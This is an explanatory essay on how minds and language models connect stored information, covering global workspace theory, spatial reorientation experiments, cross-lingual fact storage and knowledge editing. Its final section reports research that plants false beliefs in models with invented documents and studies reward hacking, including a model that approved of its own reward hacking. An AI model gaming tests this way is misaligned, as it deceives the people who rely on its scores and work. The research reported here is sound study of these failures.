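Global workspace theory describes one way a mind could make information widely available. Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as a theory of consciousness. It holds that many specialised processes in the brain work in parallel and compete for a shared workspace, which broadcasts the winning process's output to all of them. Information is conscious if it is broadcast, and unconscious if it stays within a specialised process.

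Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2001. They briefly showed people a word, followed by a blank screen or a meaningless pattern that kept them from noticing the word. Activity spread widely through the cortex when the screen was blank, but stayed in the visual areas when the pattern appeared. The unnoticed word still influenced how people responded to later words.

Broadcasting could help a mind find what it needs. If Maya's question about the footpath reaches every process at once, each can check whether it holds anything relevant, and no central process has to search everything she knows. But each process still has to detect that its information is relevant. Jack is fully conscious of the question about 23-H, so on this theory his brain has broadcast it, but he still can't recall the name.

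Broadcasting a message doesn't translate it either. If a radio station broadcasts in Finnish, everyone in range receives the signal, but only people who understand Finnish learn the news. Shanahan accepts that messages in the workspace must be "generally intelligible". He compares the workspace to a local radio station that passes on news from its listeners. A caller who reports an accident can't say "this car" or "over there" and must say something like "the bypass east of Aylsham". Processes in one brain have an easier task because they share a body and its senses. If someone notices a cat, any process in that person's brain can send or receive a message about that cat without describing which cat it is.

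This helps the processes to pick out the same cat, but they may still represent it in different formats. To say "cat", the brain needs the word, while to stroke the cat it needs the animal's position relative to the hand. VanRullen and Kanai therefore add translation as a separate part of their design:

1. Attention selects a network and copies its current output into the workspace.
2. Translators convert the output into the shared space, and from there into the format of every other network.
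3. A network can use its translation if it is connected to the workspace at the time.

Even a successful translation may go unused if the network that could use it is not connected. In 2020 this system was only a plan, but VanRullen and Kanai argued that all its components already existed separately.

### From an intention to a movement

Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about action. An intention to pick up a cup seems to have a sentence-like format, while the brain controls the arm with representations in a quite different format. Stephen Butterfill and Corrado Sinigaglia asked in 2014 how the two come to match. They argued that no single planning process could combine them, and ruled out translation because nobody knew how it would work. Christensen replies that not knowing how translation would work is an equally good reason to investigate it.

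Myrto Mylopoulos and Elisabeth Pacherie suggested in 2017 that learned associations connect intentions with movements. Christensen thinks associations are part of the answer but can't explain how skilled people fluently perform new actions. An association can connect only representations that a person already has, but someone who can pick up cups can immediately pick up an unfamiliar one from an unfamiliar shelf. Christensen concludes that there must be "systematic linkage", which connects new representations in one system with suitable new ones in the other based on their content.

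A defender of associations could reply that the intention need only be associated with a general pattern for grasping, and that the motor system fills in the details from what the person sees. This is plausible for cups. But the motor system must follow a rule that suits new cases to fill in those details, so the two sides may disagree less about what happens than about whether to call it translation. Christensen also uses the word more loosely than we might expect. In "narrow" translation, the content stays about the same, as when Maya's list becomes a map. In "broad" translation, the result only has to be suitably related to the original, as when "turn right at the church" produces the appropriate leg movements.

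Christensen also questions whether thought and movement are as separate as the puzzle requires. D.F. can grasp everyday objects normally, but often has trouble choosing the right part to grasp, such as the handle. So the damaged system, which supports conscious perception, seems to help plan movements too. In another experiment, Matthias Weigelt and colleagues asked people to open drawers and turn over cups while memorising letters written underneath. The movements made the letters harder to remember, which suggests that planning them uses some of the working memory needed for the letters.

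Two systems are easier to connect when they have something in common, and a series of small steps can connect systems that have little in common. For example, a speaker who wants to make a point has to choose a sentence, then words, then sounds, and finally movements of the mouth. Each step connects fairly similar representations, though the point and the mouth movements have almost nothing in common.

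Barn owls show how a brain can keep two systems, vision and hearing, aligned. Researchers fitted young owls with spectacles that shifted everything they saw to one side. The owls misjudged where things were at first, but adjusted over several weeks. By then, the directions their sound-sensitive brain cells responded to had shifted by the same amount as their vision. The change in vision had carried over to hearing, and it applied to the whole map of space, so the owls did not have to learn a new direction for each sound.

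### Language and the blue wall

Natural language is an obvious candidate for a common code in people. Elizabeth Spelke and her colleagues tested this idea by studying how people find their bearings after becoming disoriented.

In a rectangular room, every corner has a twin diagonally opposite. If one has a long wall on its left and a short wall on its right, so does the other. Ken Cheng found in 1986 that disoriented rats often searched for food in the twin of the correct corner, although they could have used markings on the walls to distinguish the two. In 1994, Linda Hermer and Spelke tried something similar with children aged 18 to 24 months. They hid a toy in a corner of a small room, turned the child round to disorient him or her, and let the child search. In a white room, the children divided their searches between the correct corner and its twin, since nothing distinguished them. When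 one wall was blue, adults went to the correct corner, but the children still searched both equally.

Hermer-Vazquez, Spelke and Alla Katsnelson reported in 1999 that adults made the children's mistake when they had to repeat recorded speech aloud as they heard it, but not when they had to clap along to a rhythm. Spelke's explanation is that one system represents the shape of the room and another represents colours, and that a phrase such as "left of the blue wall" lets people combine the two kinds of information.

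Later results make it hard to believe that language is necessary. Amy Learmonth, Nora Newcombe and colleagues found that toddlers did use a coloured wall when the room was four times as large, though they were too young to use phrases like this one. Valeria Sovrano and colleagues trained fish to use a blue wall to find the correct corner. In 2008, Kristin Ratliff and Newcombe reran the experiment in which adults had to repeat speech, and found that the adults could use the wall if they had clear instructions beforehand or if the room was larger. A spatial task without words disrupted their searches at least as much as repeating speech did, so the original result may have had more to do with attention than with language.

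A fish could also find the corner without combining colour and shape. It could use colour to swim towards the blue wall, then use shape to choose the correct end. The colour system and the shape system would not have to represent each other's information.

Language may still help. In 2010, Jennie Pyers, Spelke and colleagues compared deaf adults in Nicaragua who had learned a new sign language at different stages of its development. Those who learned an early form, with less consistent signs for left and right, did worse on the task than those who learned a later one. The groups may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the view that language is a useful common code for people who have it, and that minds can also combine shape and colour without it.

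### One repair, two entries

Ma and colleagues' remedy for the reversal curse does not show whether a repaired language model stores a fact once or separately for each direction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found signs of separate storage in models trained in two other ways.

In masked language modelling, the model fills in missing words using the words on both sides. The other method uses an ordinary left-to-right model, which reads a passage with gaps and then learns to predict the complete passage. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained the models on many invented relations in both directions, but gave them the test facts in only one. These are the percentages of reversed questions that the models then answered correctly:

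| Test facts | Masked language modelling | Left-to-right model with gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Simple invented relations | 100 | 99.5 |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 |
| Descriptions of fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 |

Models trained the ordinary way scored close to zero. Models trained with either of the new methods did too if the first name in a fact was never among the missing words. A model can answer "B is related to whom?" with "A" only if it has practiced producing "A".

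Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared a model's internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. The two patterns of activity were far apart, although we might expect them to be close together if both came from a single entry. The model could still use a general rule for reversing facts if the step from each fact to its reverse were consistent. To look for such a consistent step, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell these steps from steps between other pairs of facts. With the left-to-right model, the classifier could not tell reversals from steps to unrelated facts. With masked language modelling, the classifier mainly confused reversals with steps to other facts about the same subject.

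This makes separate entries the more likely explanation, but the classifier could detect only linear patterns, so the models might connect the two directions in a more complicated way. We would have to change one entry to find out whether the other depends on it.

### Telling a link from a copy

Suppose a mind gives the answer *x* in two different contexts. Both answers may depend on one stored item, or each may have its own copy. Since both explanations predict that the answers will agree, we can't decide between them by asking more questions. We can instead change the item behind the first answer from *x* to *y*, while leaving alone anything that only the second answer uses. The second answer will then become *y* if both depend on the same item, and stay *x* if each has its own copy.

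It would be hard to test Maya this way. If we told her that the bakery is 600 metres from the church, she might update both her list and her map, even if they were separate copies. With a language model, researchers can change the weights directly. They use editing methods to find the weights that seem to store a fact and adjust them just enough to replace it.

The second answer may change even if the model stores the fact in two separate copies, because the edit may have altered both. It may also stay the same even if the answers are linked, for instance if the edit only taught the model a new response to the first question without changing the stored fact. Trying several editing methods therefore helps, as does making the change from each side in turn, since a link may work in only one direction.

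### One fact in two languages

Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, used this test on models with seven billion weights, to see whether they store a fact once for all languages or separately for each. They collected about 35,000 facts in 13 languages. On average, the models knew 42.5 per cent of the facts in at least one language, but only 27.6 per cent in their best language. They then took facts that a model knew in one language, such as where Alan Turing was born, and changed the answer to a wrong one. The measure of sharing was

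Sharing from language 1 to language 2 is the number of edited facts that give the new answer in both languages, divided by the number that give it in language 1.

Agreement between languages was often much higher than sharing. Of the models tested, BLOOM, which was designed for many languages, shared the most between languages with different scripts. When it got a fact right in one of these languages, it also got it right in another 36 per cent of the time on average, but only 8.4 per cent of edits made in one language carried over to another. Sharing was greatest between languages with the same script, such as French and Italian, or Russian and Bulgarian. Three editing methods gave similar patterns. But the test required the new answer to match the expected one exactly, so a shared fact could fail if the model spelled a foreign name differently.

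Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026), in *CLM-Bench*, changed 1,000 facts at once, many of them about Chinese history and literature. The table shows how closely the answers of one model, Llama3-8B, then matched the new facts:

| Language of the edits | Match in Chinese (%) | Match in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 63.2 | 19.6 |
| English | 44.4 | 75.5 |
| Both | 63.2 | 72.7 |

These scores count matching pieces of words, so a model can score above zero without learning any new facts. Another editing method, which seems to have had little effect on this model, scored about 42 or 43 in Chinese and 20 in English whichever language Hu and colleagues edited. If the model scores roughly that without a successful edit, changing a fact in one language had almost no effect in the other. The researchers could even give the model one new answer in Chinese and a different one in English.

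These experiments test whether a model keeps two languages linked after learning a fact. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a fact learned in one language becomes available in another at all. They further trained a small English model on Persian text, after removing every sentence that mentioned any of the 437 people, places and other subjects in their test. If the model correctly gave Princeton in Persian as the place where Albert Einstein died, it must have learned this in English or guessed.

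Each question had five possible answers, and the wrong ones were plausible. When the model was right in English, it was also right in Persian 39.9 per cent of the time. A model that had seen no Persian managed 27.5 per cent, presumably by chance and from superficial clues. If the trained model guessed equally well whenever it couldn't use its English knowledge, and the share of facts it could use is *a*, then

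> 0.399 = *a* + (1 − *a*) × 0.275,

which makes *a* about 0.17. So roughly one fact in six crossed over. With the full Persian text, the figure of 39.9 per cent rose to 59.7. Removing a similar amount of text at random did no harm, so the missing facts made the difference.

The model had never seen Einstein's name in Persian, but it did slightly worse when Oji and colleagues put the missing names back in neutral sentences that revealed nothing about their subjects. Seeing a name is evidently not enough for the model to connect it with a person it has read about in another language. The model recalled facts in Persian more often when their subjects were common in the English text, but still much less reliably than with the full Persian text.

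All of these models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may share more between languages. Changes to the training text may also encourage sharing from the start. *Multilingual Knowledge Transfer under Data Constraints via Lexical Interventions* (2026) reports that models did better in eight other languages when some words in their English training text were swapped for translations. The swaps put words from two languages in the same contexts, which could help a model treat them as names for the same thing. But the improvement was on general tasks, so it is not direct evidence that the models stored each fact only once.

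### What follows from a changed fact

A correction should also change the answers that depend on it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) explains a common test of this with the musician Prince. If we edit a model to name a new person as Prince's sibling, it should give that person's profession when asked for the profession of Prince's sibling. Since Prince founded Paisley Park Records, it should also name that person when asked for the sibling of the company's founder.

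*SUIT* (2025) compares three editing methods on 100 changes of this kind. The methods scored between 0.26 and 0.50 out of 1 on questions like the one about the profession, but all three scored zero on questions like the one about the founder. Two had perfect scores when the question used another name for the same subject, so the models had the new fact but didn't use it when they had to work out whom the question was about. A score of zero for every method could partly reflect a fault in the test, and a model may fail such questions because it is bad at combining facts in general. To rule this out, we would need to know that the model could answer them before the edit.

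One remedy is to change the connected facts too. The method in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) does this and scored 9.4 per cent higher than the best earlier method on questions requiring two to four steps. But someone has to list the connected facts first. Similarly, correcting Maya's list and her map separately works as long as nobody forgets one of them.

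In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 40,000 invented documents that presented a false claim as true, for instance that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model then used the false temperature when it wrote a program for an oven and when it estimated how much a bakery would spend on maintaining its equipment. This ordinary training had wider effects than direct edits to the weights usually did. However, the documents also described many consequences of each claim, so the model may have learned some of these as separate facts instead of working them out.

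After this training, a model could still rely on conflicting views for different tasks, like Lewis with his two maps of Princeton. One model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the mistakes in a text.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found that a model could defend an idea without the idea having the expected effect on how it learned. Models that learn to "reward hack", or get a high score by exploiting faults in a test instead of doing the task, may start to behave badly in unrelated situations. Telling a model during this training that reward hacking is acceptable can prevent this, so Jose and Stastny tried to teach a model the same thing in advance, with about 56,000 invented documents. The model defended the idea in debates and approved of its own reward hacking. But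 after it learned to reward hack, it behaved worse in other situations than models that had never read the documents. Its scores for bad behaviour ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others.

The model could therefore use the idea when answering questions, but the idea did not have the intended effect on what the model learned next. Documents that linked reward hacking with particular ethical opinions did have the intended effect, as models that learned to reward hack went on to express those opinions. Jose and Stastny suggest that such documents can create a new association more reliably than override an old one.
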